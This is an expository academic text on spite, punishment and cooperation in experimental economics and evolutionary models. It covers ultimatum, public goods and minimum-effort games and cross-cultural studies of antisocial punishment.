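Schank and Miller, in a 2026 paper also called *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, simulated groups modelled on hunter-gatherers. Individuals needed resources to reproduce and had to wait between births. Generous offers, well above the minimum responders would have accepted, evolved only when the model included both groups and waiting times. Perhaps waiting makes generosity less of a sacrifice, because extra food is worth less to someone who can't yet have another child. Schank and Miller argue that models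 based on weak selection or frequent mutation can't reproduce all the patterns in experiments. Hintze and Hertwig (2016), in *The Evolution of Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, instead let the ability to recognise kin evolve, because generosity that looks irrational between strangers may make sense among relatives.

Partner choice, which André and Baumard proposed in 2011, lets responders refuse an offer and find a new partner. Suppose a responder who does this is equally likely to be proposer or responder next time. He can then expect half of the next sum on average, whatever people usually offer. If searching wastes a tenth of that expected half, leaving is worth 0.45 of the sum, so he refuses anything less. As searching wastes less, the smallest acceptable offer approaches half.

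This depends on people changing roles. If someone were always the responder, he could expect only the usual offer from a new proposer, minus the cost of searching. Proposers could then offer slightly less than usual without losing him, and offers would fall. So partner choice explains equal division among people with similar opportunities, and predicts unequal division when one side has better alternatives.

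### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares what each explanation implies once a population has settled down.

| Explanation | Does anyone have to be spiteful? | Do refusals continue? | What would distinguish it from Forber and Smead's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forber and Smead's spite | Yes | Yes, about a quarter of offers in their main example | – |
| Noisy learning | No | Yes, while new mistakes keep appearing | Refusals become rarer with experience |
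| Reputation | No | Few, mostly when proposers are uninformed | People refuse more when later proposers will hear about it |
| Chance under weak selection | No | Yes, up to half of offers as selection vanishes | Refusing brings no advantage, even over a few close competitors |
| Spatial structure | No, but refusals must hurt competing neighbours | Mainly where different strategies meet | People who refuse low offers make fair ones and live near others who do |
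| Partner choice | No | Few, since proposers offer enough to keep their partners | People refuse more when new partners are easy to find |

Most laboratory games remove reputation and partner choice, yet people still refuse low offers in them. Supporters of explanations based on reputation or partner choice must therefore assume that people bring habits from outside the laboratory. Supporters of the spite account must assume the same, because a participant in a large anonymous experiment gains nothing by lowering one stranger's earnings.

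The spite account does not easily explain why people refuse offers as large as they do. Many responders insist on close to half, but in Forber and Smead's model, refusing moderately unfair offers is advantageous only if negative assortment is extreme. Reputation and partner choice can lead responders to demand close to half without such assortment.

The offers that refusers make are more informative. In Forber and Smead's mixed population, those who refuse low offers also make them. Under partner choice or spatial structure, people who insist on a fair share should also offer one. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found both kinds of refuser in the laboratory, so neither prediction fits everyone. Fair offers can evolve in the models without spiteful players, and in the prejudice model spiteful players can become common without making offers fairer.

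## How spite and altruism change contributions to a public good

Withholding money from a public good hurts everyone else in the group, whereas refusing an unfair offer hurts one other person, and the person who withholds usually profits from it. When the marginal return m is below 1, as in the basic public goods game, selfish and spiteful players both contribute nothing. When m is above 1, each unit contributed earns the contributor more than it costs, so only a spiteful player has a reason to withhold it.

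### What a contribution costs in relative payoff

One unit contributed changes the contributor's own payoff by m − 1 and every other member's payoff by m. His lead over each of them therefore changes by

(m − 1) − m = −1

Everyone gets the same return from a contribution, but only the contributor gives up a unit to make it. Contributing can therefore raise the contributor's own payoff, but it lowers their payoff relative to everyone else's by one unit, whatever m is.

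If a player puts a weight w on the others' average payoff, contributing one unit changes his utility by m − 1 + wm. He contributes when

w > (1 − m) / m

| Marginal return m | Player contributes if w is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1/0.7 (about 1.43) | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.75 |

A player with w = −1 never contributes, however large the return. The threshold doesn't depend on what others do, so a player with a fixed weight should contribute either everything or nothing. If w applies to the total of the others' payoffs, as in Levine's model, much smaller weights have the same effect. In a group of seven, the thresholds for returns of 0.7 and 1/0.7 are then about 0.07 and −0.05.

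Fairly mild spite can greatly reduce a group's payoffs. Suppose seven players have 10 units each and m is 1/0.7. If all contribute everything, each gets 100. If one player keeps his 10 units, he gets 95.7 and the others get 85.7 each, so he gives up 4.3 to reduce each of their payoffs by 14.3. Anyone with a weight below −0.3 would do this. If all seven players have such weights, nobody contributes and each finishes with 10.

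### The spite dilemma

*The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments* (Saijo and Nakamura, 1995) tested these two returns, 0.7 and 1/0.7, on Japanese students. Each group of seven played ten rounds with one return and ten with the other. In every round, each student chose how many of 10 units to keep and how many to contribute, and an experimenter then wrote the group's total contribution on the blackboard. The "dilemma" is that, with the high return, a student earns most by contributing everything but ranks highest by contributing nothing.

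When contributing was profitable, the students gave too little, and the shortfall was at least as large as the excess they gave when contributing wasn't profitable. Saijo and Nakamura concluded that some students cared more about their rank than about their earnings.

In *The Spite Dilemma Revisited*, Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007) published the choices of 56 of these students, who took part at the University of Tsukuba in 1991. The researchers repeated the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai in 2006. The table shows average contributions out of 10.

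| Students | Return they played first | m = 0.7 | m = 1/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba | Low | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Tsukuba | High | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Shanghai | Low | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Shanghai | High | 3.6 | 7.4 |

Few of the Tsukuba students behaved as a fixed weight predicts. With the high return, only nine of the 56 contributed everything in all ten rounds, and none contributed zero in all ten. Many chose amounts in between. They may have been trading earnings against rank, as Saijo and Nakamura supposed, but a player who values both at a constant rate would still contribute everything or nothing. The intermediate amounts imply either a more complicated preference or some confusion.

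Withholding in this game can be better evidence of spite than refusing an unfair offer, which may only reflect a dislike of inequality. A player who withholds while the others contribute gives up money to get further ahead, which someone who dislikes inequality would not do. The evidence is weaker if the others withhold too, because a player may then withhold only to avoid falling behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who expects nobody else to contribute withholds if α, the strength of his dislike of being behind, is above 0.43.

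### Mistakes that look like spite

When contributing everything is the most profitable choice, every mistake lowers contributions and looks like spite. With the low return, contributing nothing is most profitable, so every mistake raises contributions and looks like kindness.

Students also lost less from a mistake with the high return. In the payoff tables for the Shanghai experiment, which copied the original design, a student lost 9 points by contributing one unit too many with the low return, but about 5 by contributing one unit too few with the high return. If people make more mistakes when they lose less from them, they would undercontribute with the high return by more than they overcontribute with the low one, even if nobody is spiteful.

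One way around this problem is to put the most profitable contribution in the middle of the range, so that people can give either more or less than that amount. Saijo, Yamato and colleagues (2000) did this in *Voluntary Participation Game Experiments with a Non-Excludable Public Good*, using pairs of students who had 24 units each. Each student's payoff depended on both the amount he kept and the size of the public good, and was highest with some of each. If both students were selfish, each would invest 8 units and earn 7,345 points.

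In the control treatment, 20 students had to take part in the investment stage. They played 15 paid rounds, never with the same partner twice, and invested 7.24 on average. Random mistakes can't easily explain this shortfall, since players choosing at random from 0 to 24 would invest 12 on average, which would raise the result.

Students could reduce their partner's payoff substantially while losing little themselves. If one student invested 7 instead of 8 while the other invested 8, the first lost 5 points, getting 7,340, and the other lost 819, getting 6,526. A student who put any weight below about −0.006 on the partner's payoff would therefore prefer to invest 7. Four students wrote on their record sheets that they had chosen 6 or 7 to lower their partner's payoff by more than their own.

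The average remained significantly below 8 when the researchers excluded these four students, and also when they excluded the students' partners. Others may have had the same motive without writing it down. But because investing 7 reduces a player's payoff so little, the choice is weak evidence of any motive. Someone who expected a partner to invest 9 would earn most by investing 7. Part of the gap comes from rounding, because selfish players would each invest 7.69 if they could choose fractions.

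Kumakawa, Saijo and Yamato (2011), in *Isolating and identifying motivations*, found no such shortfall in another two-person game. Selfish players would invest 8 units between them, or 4 each on average. Participants whose payoff table showed how both players' choices affected their earnings invested amounts not significantly different from 4. Those with a less informative table invested more. If both players were investing 4, a player who cut their investment to 3 would have lost 3 points and reduced the other's earnings by 223, so spite required almost as small a sacrifice as in the earlier experiment.

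This result weakens the case for widespread spite but doesn't rule spite out. When participants knew that their partner had the same payoffs, about a tenth of choices were investments of 16, which would be best for the pair if both chose it. These choices raised the average, so some other participants may have invested less than 4 without pulling the average significantly below the prediction.

### Contributions in other countries

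Brunton, Hasan and Mestelman repeated the original spite-dilemma experiment in Canada in 2001 and found no spiteful behaviour, according to Saijo and colleagues. The Shanghai students also contributed more than the Tsukuba students, and 22 of the 56 contributed everything in every high-return round. In a questionnaire, more than half of the Shanghai students said they had realised withholding would put them ahead of the others but had preferred to earn more.

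The gap between Shanghai and Tsukuba is no larger than the effect of playing order. With the high return, Shanghai students contributed about 1.5 units more than Tsukuba students. In both places, students who had played the low-return rounds first contributed 1.5 to 1.7 units more than those who had not. The comparison also involves one university in each country and sessions 15 years apart. Its significance tests overstate the certainty of the difference because they treat the 280 choices in each condition as independent, when they came from only 28 people in four groups.

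Brandts, Saijo and Schram (2000), in *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors*, used a different design in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. Participants in groups of four had nine tokens each. In every round, they chose how many to contribute at each of ten possible returns, and a die throw then decided which return counted. The table shows how often participants departed from the most profitable choice.

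| Country | Tokens kept when contributing was profitable | Tokens contributed when it cost the giver but helped the group |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11% | 22% |
| Netherlands | 6% | 28% |
| Spain | 3% | 16% |
| United States | 13% | 23% |

Americans kept slightly more than the Japanese when contributing was profitable, but none of the differences between countries was significant once the researchers controlled for age, sex and field of study. Because they had only 48 groups, they could have missed moderate differences.

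Researchers ran extra sessions in Japan and the Netherlands to test whether mistakes alone could explain participants' unprofitable choices. They set the returns so that keeping a token by mistake cost as much as contributing one by mistake. Participants kept about 9 per cent of their tokens when contributing was profitable, but contributed 36 per cent when keeping them was profitable. Equally costly mistakes should have been equally common, so some participants must have wanted to cooperate.

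Spite can explain little of the 9 per cent. Even with a return of 10, where only a weight below −0.9 would justify keeping a token, participants kept about 5 per cent, and most of this was probably error. With a return of 1/0.7, the same as in the original experiment at Tsukuba, participants in both countries contributed about 89 per cent of their tokens. The Tsukuba participants had contributed 75 or 58 per cent, depending on the order of play.

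Brandts and colleagues suggest that comparing ten returns at once made people think harder, and that the original students may have withheld contributions on impulse. They also mention that the payoff tables differed and that the Tsukuba students may have been unusual.

### When people can stay out

In the experiments so far, spite could only reduce the public good. Saijo, Yamato and colleagues found the opposite effect when students could decide whether to take part. Their main treatment used the same payoffs as the control but added an earlier stage, in which both students simultaneously chose whether to join or stay out. Someone who stayed out invested nothing but still benefited from whatever the other invested. Each student learned the other's decision before investing.

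A selfish student who has joined alone does best to invest 11. The table shows a player's own payoff if everyone invests selfishly.

| | Other joins | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Player joins** | 7,345 | 2,658 |
| **Player stays out** | 8,278 | 706 |

This is a Hawk–Dove game, in which staying out is the better choice if the other joins and joining is better if the other stays out. In a large population of selfish players, the share who join, p, should settle where both choices earn the same:

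7,345p + 2,658(1 − p) = 8,278p + 706(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.68, with everyone earning 5,829 on average.

Sixty students in three sessions played 15 paid rounds, again with a new partner each time. They joined 80 per cent of the time. A curve fitted to the data rises from 68 per cent in the first round to about 85 per cent in the last. Participation was significantly above the prediction in nine rounds, including the last six.

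The reason seems to be that students who joined alone usually invested less than 11, which lowered the payoff of the student who stayed out. *Non-Excludable Public Good Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2003), a later version of the study that appeared in a journal in 2004, reports 136 cases in which only one student joined. That student invested less than 11 in 92 of them, exactly 11 in 43 and more than 11 in one. The average investment was 6.90. A lone joiner who invested 7 instead of 11 gave up 448 points and reduced the other student's payoff by 4,260.

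| Outcome | Predicted payoff | Average payoff in the first five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 7,345 | 6,570 |
| Player joins alone | 2,658 | 2,049 |
| Player stays out, other joins | 8,278 | 4,795 |
| Both stay out | 706 | 706 |

With the payoffs the students actually received, joining was the better choice whatever the other player did. In two of the three sessions, students were also more likely to join if they had earned more the last time they joined, relative to the last time they stayed out.

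In the three sessions, 5, 8 and 11 students had not seen a lone joiner underinvest during the practice rounds. The more such students a session had, the fewer students joined in its first paid round. Three sessions are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the idea that students join because they have learned what happens to those who stay out.

Risk may also have contributed. Payoffs from staying out vary more than payoffs from joining, so cautious people might join more than 68 per cent of the time even if nobody were spiteful. But caution doesn't explain why lone joiners invested so little or why participation rose.

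### How much spite is useful

We can use the same payoff table to work out what players with other weights would do. Suppose both players have the same weight and know it.

| w of both players | Each invests if both join | Each then earns | Lone joiner invests | Lone joiner earns | Other earns by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7,345 | 11 | 2,658 | 8,278 |
| −0.1 | 7 | 6,478 | 9 | 2,523 | 5,907 |
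| −0.25 | 6 | 5,515 | 7 | 2,210 | 4,018 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 3,508 | 4 | 1,536 | 2,017 |
| −1 | 0 | 706 | 0 | 706 | 706 |

Mildly spiteful players (w = −0.1) always join, because staying out earns them only 5,907 when the other joins. They earn 6,478, more than the 5,829 that selfish players average. Players with w = −0.25 also join, but they invest so little that they earn only 5,515. Players with w = −1 invest nothing. Spite therefore raises earnings here only if it is mild enough that players who join still invest a reasonable amount.

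Mild altruism has the opposite effect because it rewards the player who stays out. A lone joiner with w = 0.05 would invest 13, and the player who stayed out would earn 11,158. This makes staying out so attractive that predicted participation falls to about 40 per cent and average earnings to about 4,740.

The students seem to have been harsher towards those who had stayed out. When both joined, they invested 7.26 on average, which suggests a weight between 0 and −0.1. Those who joined alone invested 6.90 on average, which suggests a weight closer to −0.25. These weights are rough estimates because averages don't show differences between people.

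Cason and colleagues call it "punishably" spiteful to underinvest against someone who stayed out, and "rivalistically" spiteful to underinvest against someone who joined. Pure rivalry fits the results badly. A purely rivalrous student (w = −1) who expected a partner to invest 8 would have invested only 2, but most students invested close to 8 when both had joined. Such a student would also have had little reason to join, since a player who stays out can never earn less than their partner.

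Dislike of inequality fits much better. A lone joiner who invests anything earns less than the other person, so disliking being behind has the same effect as a negative weight. Fehr and Schmidt had used other experiments to estimate how common different values of α are. Their estimates imply that 30 per cent of lone joiners should invest 11, 30 per cent 6, 30 per cent 4 and the rest 1. That gives an average of 6.4, close to the 6.90 that the students invested. The experiment therefore can't show whether lone joiners wanted to hurt the other person, to narrow the gap or to punish an unfair choice.

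Lone joiners had nothing to gain from teaching a partner to join, since they never met the same person again. The benefit went to that person's later partners, who met someone more willing to join. Each lone joiner who underinvested therefore gave up some payoff to improve other people's future rounds, as people sometimes do in games with a separate punishment stage. Six of the nine lone joiners in the final round still invested less than 11.

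The wording of the instructions also made some difference. In two sessions, the instructions called the other student "your opponent", and pairs who had both joined invested 7.05 each on average. In the third session, the instructions said "the person you are paired with", and the average was 7.47, not significantly different from the 8 predicted for selfish players. The wording had almost no effect on lone joiners. Rivalry between people who both join may depend partly on how an experimenter describes the game, while the response to someone who stays out seems less sensitive to the description.

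### Japanese and American students

For *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and Yamato (2000) ran the two-stage game with 40 students at two American universities and compared the results with those of the 60 Japanese students. They excluded one of the 40, who had misunderstood the game.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average participation | 80% | 69% |
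| Lone joiners who invested exactly 11 | 32% | 63% |

The Americans joined almost exactly as often as the theory for selfish players predicts. Most Americans who joined alone chose the most profitable investment, so staying out remained the better choice when the other player joined. In the last five rounds, the Japanese students earned a significantly larger share of what was available than the Americans did.

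This comparison is stronger than the one between Tsukuba and Shanghai because it includes two universities in each country. Participation differed at the 10 per cent significance level in five of the six comparisons between a Japanese and an American session, but in none of the four comparisons between sessions in the same country. However, there were only five sessions, and students in the same session influenced each other's later choices.

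In *The Experimental Method*, Saijo (2006) summed up this line of work as the "spiteful Japanese" thesis. By his account, some Japanese students acted spitefully at first and cooperated later, while American students behaved roughly as game theory predicts.

The evidence doesn't support a general national trait of spite. The four-country study found about as much apparent spite in the United States as in Japan, and in the four-country ultimatum experiments, Japanese responders refused offers less often than American ones. The remaining difference is between particular groups of students in the 1990s, mainly in how they treated someone who had stayed out. Different views about what is fair could explain it as well as a greater wish to harm others could.

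### When the lowest effort counts

In some joint tasks, the result depends on whoever does least. A convoy, for example, moves only as fast as its slowest ship, so extra effort by the others is wasted. Economists study such tasks with the minimum-effort game. Suppose each member of a group chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns twice the group's lowest effort minus his own effort. Each member then earns 7 if everyone chooses 7, but only 1 if everyone chooses 1.

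A selfish player does best to match the lowest effort he expects from the others. If they all choose 7, he chooses 7, and if he expects the lowest to be 3, he chooses 3. Selfish players can therefore get stuck at any level. Altruism doesn't help a group that is stuck at 1, because a member who raises his effort alone lowers his own payoff without helping anybody.

Rivalry within a group lowers effort. If all members choose effort 7 and one drops to 6, he earns 6 and the others earn 5. He gives up 1 to take 2 from each of them, which is worthwhile to him if his weight w on their average payoff is below −0.5, the same threshold as in a linear public goods game with m = 2. Members with w = −1 would keep undercutting each other until everyone chose 1. One such member is enough to bring down the whole group's effort, and selfish members who only suspect there is one have a reason to lower their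 own.

Competition between groups can instead improve coordination. In *Competition as a coordination device*, Riechmann and Weimann (2008) attributed poor coordination in their experiments to strategic uncertainty (players not knowing what the others will do). A suitably designed competition between groups removed this uncertainty almost completely.

A bonus for the better group illustrates why this can work. Suppose one group's lowest effort is 7, a rival group's is 6, and each member of the group with the higher minimum gets an extra 4. If a member of the leading group drops to 6, the whole group now loses the bonus, so his payoff falls from 11 to 6 and his teammates' from 11 to 5. Undercutting lowers his payoff by 5, instead of 1 without the bonus, and is worthwhile only if his weight is below about −0.83. Members can also be more confident that their teammates will keep their effort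 up, because everyone has more to lose. And if they want to beat the other group more than each other, they have another reason to work hard.

Myung (2013), in *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition*, also found that a competitive environment improved coordination in this game. People from well-coordinated groups were then more likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they played only once.

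More recent evidence suggests that many people don't try to do less than the rest of their group, even without such competition. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked participants in a repeated minimum-effort game to predict the lowest effort among the others. Many consistently chose a higher effort than they predicted. In a single round, this loses them money and leaves them behind the person who does least, so neither selfishness nor rivalry explains it. It could still be profitable over many rounds if the others follow their example.

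## When costly harm works as punishment and when it blocks cooperation

In the voluntary participation experiments, the only way someone who joined alone could hurt the person who had stayed out was to invest less in the public good. Other experiments add a separate stage to the public goods game, in which players see what each member contributed and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings, often at a price of 1 unit for every 3 the target loses. Such harm is punishment if it depends on what the target did, as when a player fines only those who contributed less than he did. It can also be selfish, altruistic or spiteful, depending on who benefits later.

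### Who gains from a fine

Suppose a player in a group of four pays 1 to take 3 from a free-rider, and the marginal return m is 0.4. If the free-rider then contributes 10 more units than he otherwise would, he loses another 6, and each other member of whatever group he is then in gains 4. The table adds up these effects.

| What the free-rider does next | Punisher | Free-rider | Other members of his group | The punishment is |
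|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes 10 more in the same group | +3 | −9 | +4 each | Selfish |
| Contributes 10 more in a new group | −1 | −9 | +4 each | Altruistic towards the new group |
| Carries on as before | −1 | −3 | 0 | Spiteful |

In the first case, the punisher comes out ahead if the free-rider contributes more than 2.5 extra units. Clutton-Brock and Parker's classic biological definition of punishment, as Raihani and Bshary describe it, covers only this case because it requires the punisher to gain from the target's better behaviour. A possible example involves cleaner fish, which eat parasites off client fish but prefer the clients' protective mucus. The clients may punish them to make them stick to parasites.

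According to Elster (2005), the economist Ernst Fehr calls the second case altruistic punishment. The punisher need not intend to help anyone. An angry player who only wants to hurt a free-rider can still benefit the free-rider's next group.

### What a fine does to the punisher's standing

A player who pays 1 to take 3 from someone gains 2 relative to that person but loses 1 relative to everybody else. In a group of n, the others' average falls by 3/(n − 1), so the punisher's payoff relative to that average changes by

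3/(n − 1) − 1

| Group size | Change in relative payoff |
|---|---|
| 2 | +2 |
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 |
| 12 | −0.73 |

This is Schaffer's condition applied to the group instead of the population. Punishing raises a player's relative payoff only if the group has fewer than four members. In a group of four, a player with w = −1 is indifferent to punishing, and a less spiteful player prefers to keep his money.

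As in Morgan and Steiglitz's model, numbers stop mattering if players compare themselves with one particular rival instead of the average.

People who dislike inequality enough may punish a free-rider together even though none of them would punish alone. Suppose three members of a group contribute 20 units each and the fourth contributes nothing, so the contributors earn 24 and the free-rider 44. If one contributor pays 1 to punish, he narrows the free-rider's lead by 2 but falls 1 behind each of the other two contributors. In Fehr and Schmidt's model these changes cancel out, leaving him worse off by the 1 he spent. If the other two are also punishing, however, joining in brings him level with them, and he will do so if α + β is above 1.5.

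Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, concluded that participants in these experiments coordinate and punish defectors because they dislike having less than others.

### Fines and contributions

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested whether punishment raises contributions. In Zurich, 112 students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round and a marginal return of 0.4. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new, randomly chosen group every round. The table gives average contributions.

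| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, more than four fifths of students contributed everything in the last round with punishment. If all the players had been selfish, none would have paid to punish in that round, so none would have had a reason to contribute.

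At first, fines cost the groups more than they gained from extra contributions. Groups that stayed together earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onward, and about 20 per cent more in the last round. Groups whose members changed earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds. A three-round experiment would therefore have made punishment look wasteful.

The price of punishment makes the students' motives hard to identify. The first punishment point cost 1 token and took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings, which in the example above would be 4.4 tokens from the free-rider but only 2.4 from a contributor. In a group of four, punishment improves a player's standing only if the harm is more than three times the cost. A student with w = −1 would therefore fine the free-rider and leave the contributor alone, and this pure rivalry would look like enforcing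 a fair rule. Raihani and Bshary note more generally that percentage fines let punishers hurt defectors more than cooperators.

The fines themselves may not have changed anybody's behaviour. In the groups that stayed together, students who were fined for contributing less than the full amount raised their contribution in the next round in 89 per cent of cases. But they may have done so because the others were contributing more. Studies of pairs that separate the two effects found that people responded to a partner's cooperation and that punishment had no further effect. In some experiments, punishment made people less cooperative.

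This objection doesn't explain why students who had just finished ten rounds without punishment sharply raised their contributions as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had been fined. The threat of a fine may therefore have more effect than being fined.

### Changing the price of harm

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, tested whether people still punish when they cannot gain on the target. Swiss students in groups of three chose once between cooperating and defecting. Each earned 36 if all cooperated and 20 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 44 and the two cooperators 24 each. The students could then pay to reduce each other's earnings. For 120 students, each token spent took 2.5 from a defector or 3.33 from a cooperator. For the other 93, each token took only 1 from either, so punishing could not change the difference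 between the punisher's earnings and the target's. The table shows how many punished.

| | Harm exceeds cost | Harm equals cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who punished defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators who punished other cooperators | 6.8% | 0 |
| Defectors who punished cooperators | 34.0% | 0 |
| Defectors who punished other defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |

Cooperators who punished took about 8 tokens from each defector in both versions, so they spent about two and a half times as much when harm was expensive. Hetzer and Sornette's explanation does not fit this result, because a cooperator who pays 1 token to take 1 is still just as far behind the defector. Falk and colleagues conclude that the cooperators wanted to retaliate against people who had treated them unfairly.

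They attribute punishment by defectors to a wish to increase their lead, which would explain why it vanished when harm equalled cost. But it could also have vanished simply because harm became more expensive. Someone who puts a weight of −0.5 on another person's payoff will pay 1 to destroy 2.5 but not to destroy 1, even if he never compares the two payoffs. Both explanations also predict that defectors would mainly punish cooperators, who lost more per token, yet defectors punished each other about as often. The experiment does establish that defectors were much less willing than cooperators to pay for harm.

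The students in these two versions stated in advance whom they would punish in each possible situation. In a further test, 102 students responded to actual choices, and only four of the 23 defectors (17 per cent) punished cooperators. With so few defectors, the true rate is uncertain.

### Fining the people who contribute

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a public goods game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, and it cost a student 1 token to take 3 from someone else. The paper defines antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did.

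Students fined free-riders to a fairly similar extent in every city, but antisocial punishment varied greatly. The table lists six of them, from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions out of 20.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
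| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Across all 16, the correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90. Antisocial punishment can't explain all of this correlation, because students in the cities with more of it already contributed less in the first round, before anyone could have been fined. But among groups that initially contributed the same amount, those with more antisocial punishment contributed less in later rounds.

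A desire to maximise relative payoff, which Herrmann and colleagues mention as a possible motive, explains these fines poorly. At this price and group size, a fine doesn't change the punisher's payoff relative to the group average. The motive could explain the fines only if students compared themselves with the particular person they fined.

Revenge is a better-supported explanation. Students fined contributors more after receiving more fines in the previous round, an effect that was clear in seven cities. Fines were anonymous, so a free-rider seeking revenge could only guess that high contributors were responsible. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people resent those who make them look bad, or punish anyone who behaves differently from the rest of the group.

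Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. With only 16 groups of students, such correlations can't show which national differences matter.

This also happens in larger groups. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) studied the punishment of "unduly self-sacrificing" contributors in groups of twelve that changed every round. In a group of that size, harming one person improves a player's standing against the average only if the harm is more than eleven times what it costs the player.

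### Harm with nothing to correct

In money-burning experiments, participants have equal or unequal amounts of money and can destroy some of what others have, but nobody has done anything beforehand that a punisher could want to correct. In an experiment by Zizzo and Oswald (2001), most participants paid to burn other people's money, and the richest lost the most. In one by Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), pairs of players could destroy some of each other's money, and they did so in almost 40 per cent of decisions when they had no reason to fear retaliation.

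The same motives probably explain some of the harm in punishment experiments, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, since the cooperators in Falk and colleagues' experiment almost never punished each other. The losses of the richest in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment also suggest that many burners disliked being behind and did not simply enjoy destruction.

Laboratory games may exaggerate both kinds of harm by offering few alternatives. Raihani and Bshary cite field studies in which people often let offences go unpunished. Outside the laboratory, people can refuse to help the offender, move away, or arrange compensation for the victim.

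### How punishment spreads in models

Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that punishment can keep almost any behaviour common, whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose following a custom lowers each person's payoff by 2 and helps nobody. If three neighbours would each give up 1 to take 3 from anyone who breaks the custom, a person who breaks it saves 2 but loses 9. Everyone therefore follows the custom, and the neighbours rarely have to punish anyone. The same threat could make people contribute to a public good or stop them from contributing.

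Someone who follows the custom but never punishes still has a small advantage over those who punish, because punishing a person who breaks the custom also harms the punisher. Biologists and economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. One of Boyd and Richerson's solutions was to punish people who fail to punish.

Harming others can also benefit an individual by discouraging attacks. In a model by Johnstone and Bshary (2004), observers are less likely to attack individuals they have seen harming others, which can allow costly harm to persist. If harming someone lowers the individual's payoff by 1 and each attack would lower it by 3, the harm is worthwhile when it prevents more than one attack for every three times the individual does it. Johnstone and Bshary called this spite, but by the reasoning of Patel and colleagues it is selfish, because the individual gains more than it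 loses.

This kind of reputation protects its owner whether the victim was a free-rider or a contributor, so it doesn't necessarily help the group, though a reputation for punishing only free-riders might. Raihani and Bshary cite a model in which people who punish on others' behalf benefit because their future partners know they did so, which is likely when the same small group of people keep meeting.

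Many models allow players to fine free-riders but not contributors. According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, Rand and Nowak (2011) allowed every kind of punishment and found that punishment no longer increased cooperation. They also found that selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions.

Their players could also stay out of the public good. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) describes the standard version of this game, in which staying out gives a higher payoff than belonging to a group where nobody contributes, but a lower one than widespread cooperation. This option can help cooperation start, because people leave groups full of free-riders, and contributors can then do well in the groups that form afterwards. But if those who free-ride or stay out can fine contributors, they can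 stop cooperation from spreading.

*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) also included all possible strategies. Coordinated punishment of free-riders could emerge in its model, but antisocial and opportunistic players limited how long it lasted. Cooperation did better in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021), where players drew the resources for punishment from a common pool. Altruistic punishment evolved and increased cooperation without kinship, reputation or a similar mechanism. Punishment can therefore evolve against free-riders or against contributors, and a model that rules out punishment of contributors cannot show that punishment will favour cooperation.

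### Whether human cooperation had spiteful origins

The anthropologist Frank Marlowe and colleagues argued in 2011 that human cooperation had "spiteful" origins. They used "spiteful punishment" to mean angry retaliation by the victim, not punishment by a third party the offender hasn't harmed. In their cross-cultural experiments, people in small societies gave less in the dictator game than people in large ones, but were just as ready to refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. People in small societies punished more readily when they were the victims, while people in large societies were more likely to punish on behalf of a stranger.

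If early human societies resembled the small ones, retaliation probably came first. It could also have been enough to start cooperation. Suppose a thief takes 2 from someone, who then gives up 1 to make the thief lose 3. The thief ends up 1 worse off and has a reason to leave that person alone. A victim who prevents further thefts in this way recovers what he gave up, so the retaliation is selfish in the long run, even if he acts purely out of anger.

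One reply is that third-party punishment also occurs in small-scale societies. Krasnow (2016) notes that uninvolved observers there, as in industrialised populations, often pay to punish people who give little in the dictator game.

In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026) coded passages from ethnographers' descriptions of 60 largely nonindustrial societies. They found third-party punishment in about 37 per cent of the passages and retaliation by victims in only 3 per cent. By their criteria, 94 per cent of the societies had third-party punishment and 67 per cent had retaliation.

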